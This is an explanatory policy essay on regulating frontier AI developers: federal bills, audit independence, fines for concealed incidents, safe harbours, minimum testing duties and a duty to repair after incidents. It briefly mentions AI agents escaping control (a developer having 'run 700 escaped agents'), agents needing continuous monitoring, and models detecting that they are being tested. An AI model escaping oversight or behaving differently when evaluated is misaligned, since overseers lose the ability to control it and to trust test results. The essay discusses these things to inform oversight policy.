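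The three main federal bills pending in December 2026 would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ on who would do the testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would use independent verification organisations. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

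Government evaluators do not depend on developers for fees, but governments struggle to hire people with the right skills. Private auditors may have the skills but also a reason to please their clients. With so few developers, losing one client could ruin an audit firm. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor and billing the developer. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report, accepts that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. One of its writers has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

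### Penalties and protection

Warning letters have been enough to get nearly all British employers to file reports, but they have done little about false figures. AI laws should therefore treat late reports differently from false or missing ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would lose $20 million in contracts if it disclosed an incident, and that it has a 10 percent chance of being caught if it conceals the incident. If caught, it loses the contracts and also pays a fine. Concealing the incident has a higher expected cost than disclosing it only if the fine is above $180 million, because 0.1 × (180 + 20) = 20. If investigators could catch half of concealed incidents, a fine above $20 million would be enough. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Raising it would help, but better detection would reduce the fine needed.

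Heavy fines can also produce reports that nobody needs. Shen and colleagues note that after American law began to require sesame on allergen labels, more foods listed it, since companies were less likely to be penalized for listing it unnecessarily than for leaving it out. Large fines are best suited to deliberate falsehoods and concealed incidents. A developer that reports a borderline case late but honestly should pay much less.

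Protecting developers who report promptly would also encourage reporting. American pilots get limited immunity if they report their mistakes quickly, and GovAI recommends testing a similar safe harbour for AI developers. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes combining protection from liability with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The case for some protection is stronger since California's attorney general used OpenAI's publications against the company.

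But the aviation scheme protects individual pilots from a regulator's penalties and excludes accidents. A rule that protected a wealthy company from lawsuits by its victims would be much harder to justify, and could let a reckless developer escape liability by reporting an incident. A narrower rule would stop the state from fining a developer over facts it reported promptly, but would leave victims free to sue. It would not cover deliberate violations or incidents that the developer should have prevented after an earlier warning.

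Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. Anonymity works for pilots because there are so many of them. There are only a handful of AI developers, so readers could probably guess which one had run 700 escaped agents, and anonymity would protect developers only in minor cases.

### A minimum duty to test

Arnold and Llerena apply to AI the argument that a duty to disclose hazards can discourage firms from looking for them. They conclude that the law should set minimum requirements for risk assessments. Charnock and colleagues likewise worry that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage developers from examining that governance closely.

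This is mostly theory, and no study has measured whether SB 53 has reduced testing. But there is evidence that developers find more incidents when they look. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Matias and Zhang write, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A duty to monitor internal agents continuously might have revealed them sooner.

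Choosing which tests to require is harder. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting scores on two public benchmarks of research and coding ability, but admit that the best models may be approaching the top scores, which would make the results less informative. Developers can also optimize for a fixed test. Lawmakers could instead require a minimum effort, such as several weeks of outside testing for each major internal model and automatic monitoring of all the developer's agents. A developer could meet that requirement with lazy testing, so auditors would still have to judge the quality. The developer should also have to list the risks it did not test for.

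Critics suspect that OpenAI's request for stricter monitoring would mainly burden its competitors. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, argues that the costs could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI itself warned California's governor in 2025 that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs that large firms can.

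The charge is weaker while SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Stricter rules that applied only to large developers would give start-ups an advantage. The concern would become serious if lawmakers extended expensive monitoring to small developers, or if OpenAI's narrow definition replaced a broader one. Kimura also accepts that the rules might help OpenAI and still be necessary for safety. A company's motive for proposing a rule is a reason to read the wording carefully, but it does not make the rule bad.

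### A duty to act on the result

SB 53 holds a developer only to the framework it wrote for itself. The coalition letter argues that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards. GovAI's proposal is more modest. After an incident, developers would have to plan how to fix the failure, officials would check that they had done so, and other developers would learn from it. A duty to repair is easier to write than a general safety standard because the incident has already shown what went wrong.

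All three federal bills would go further by letting the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, MONITOR would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That liability could also encourage testing, since developers who expect to pay for damage have a reason to look for hazards before they cause harm. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

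Once a report can stop a release, developers have more to gain from making it look good. The European pay directive's 5 percent trigger gives employers a similar incentive, but an AI developer has far more money at stake than an employer facing a pay assessment. The law should therefore not rely on a developer's own tests to decide whether a report has serious consequences. Having evaluators choose their own tests would make manipulation harder, though some models would still detect that they were being tested.

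*Trust but Verify* calls the resulting choice an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench ineffective rules while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. It proposes using disclosure to gather evidence for later laws. That works only if the evidence arrives in time, and the delay could be long, since most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. The commerce secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.
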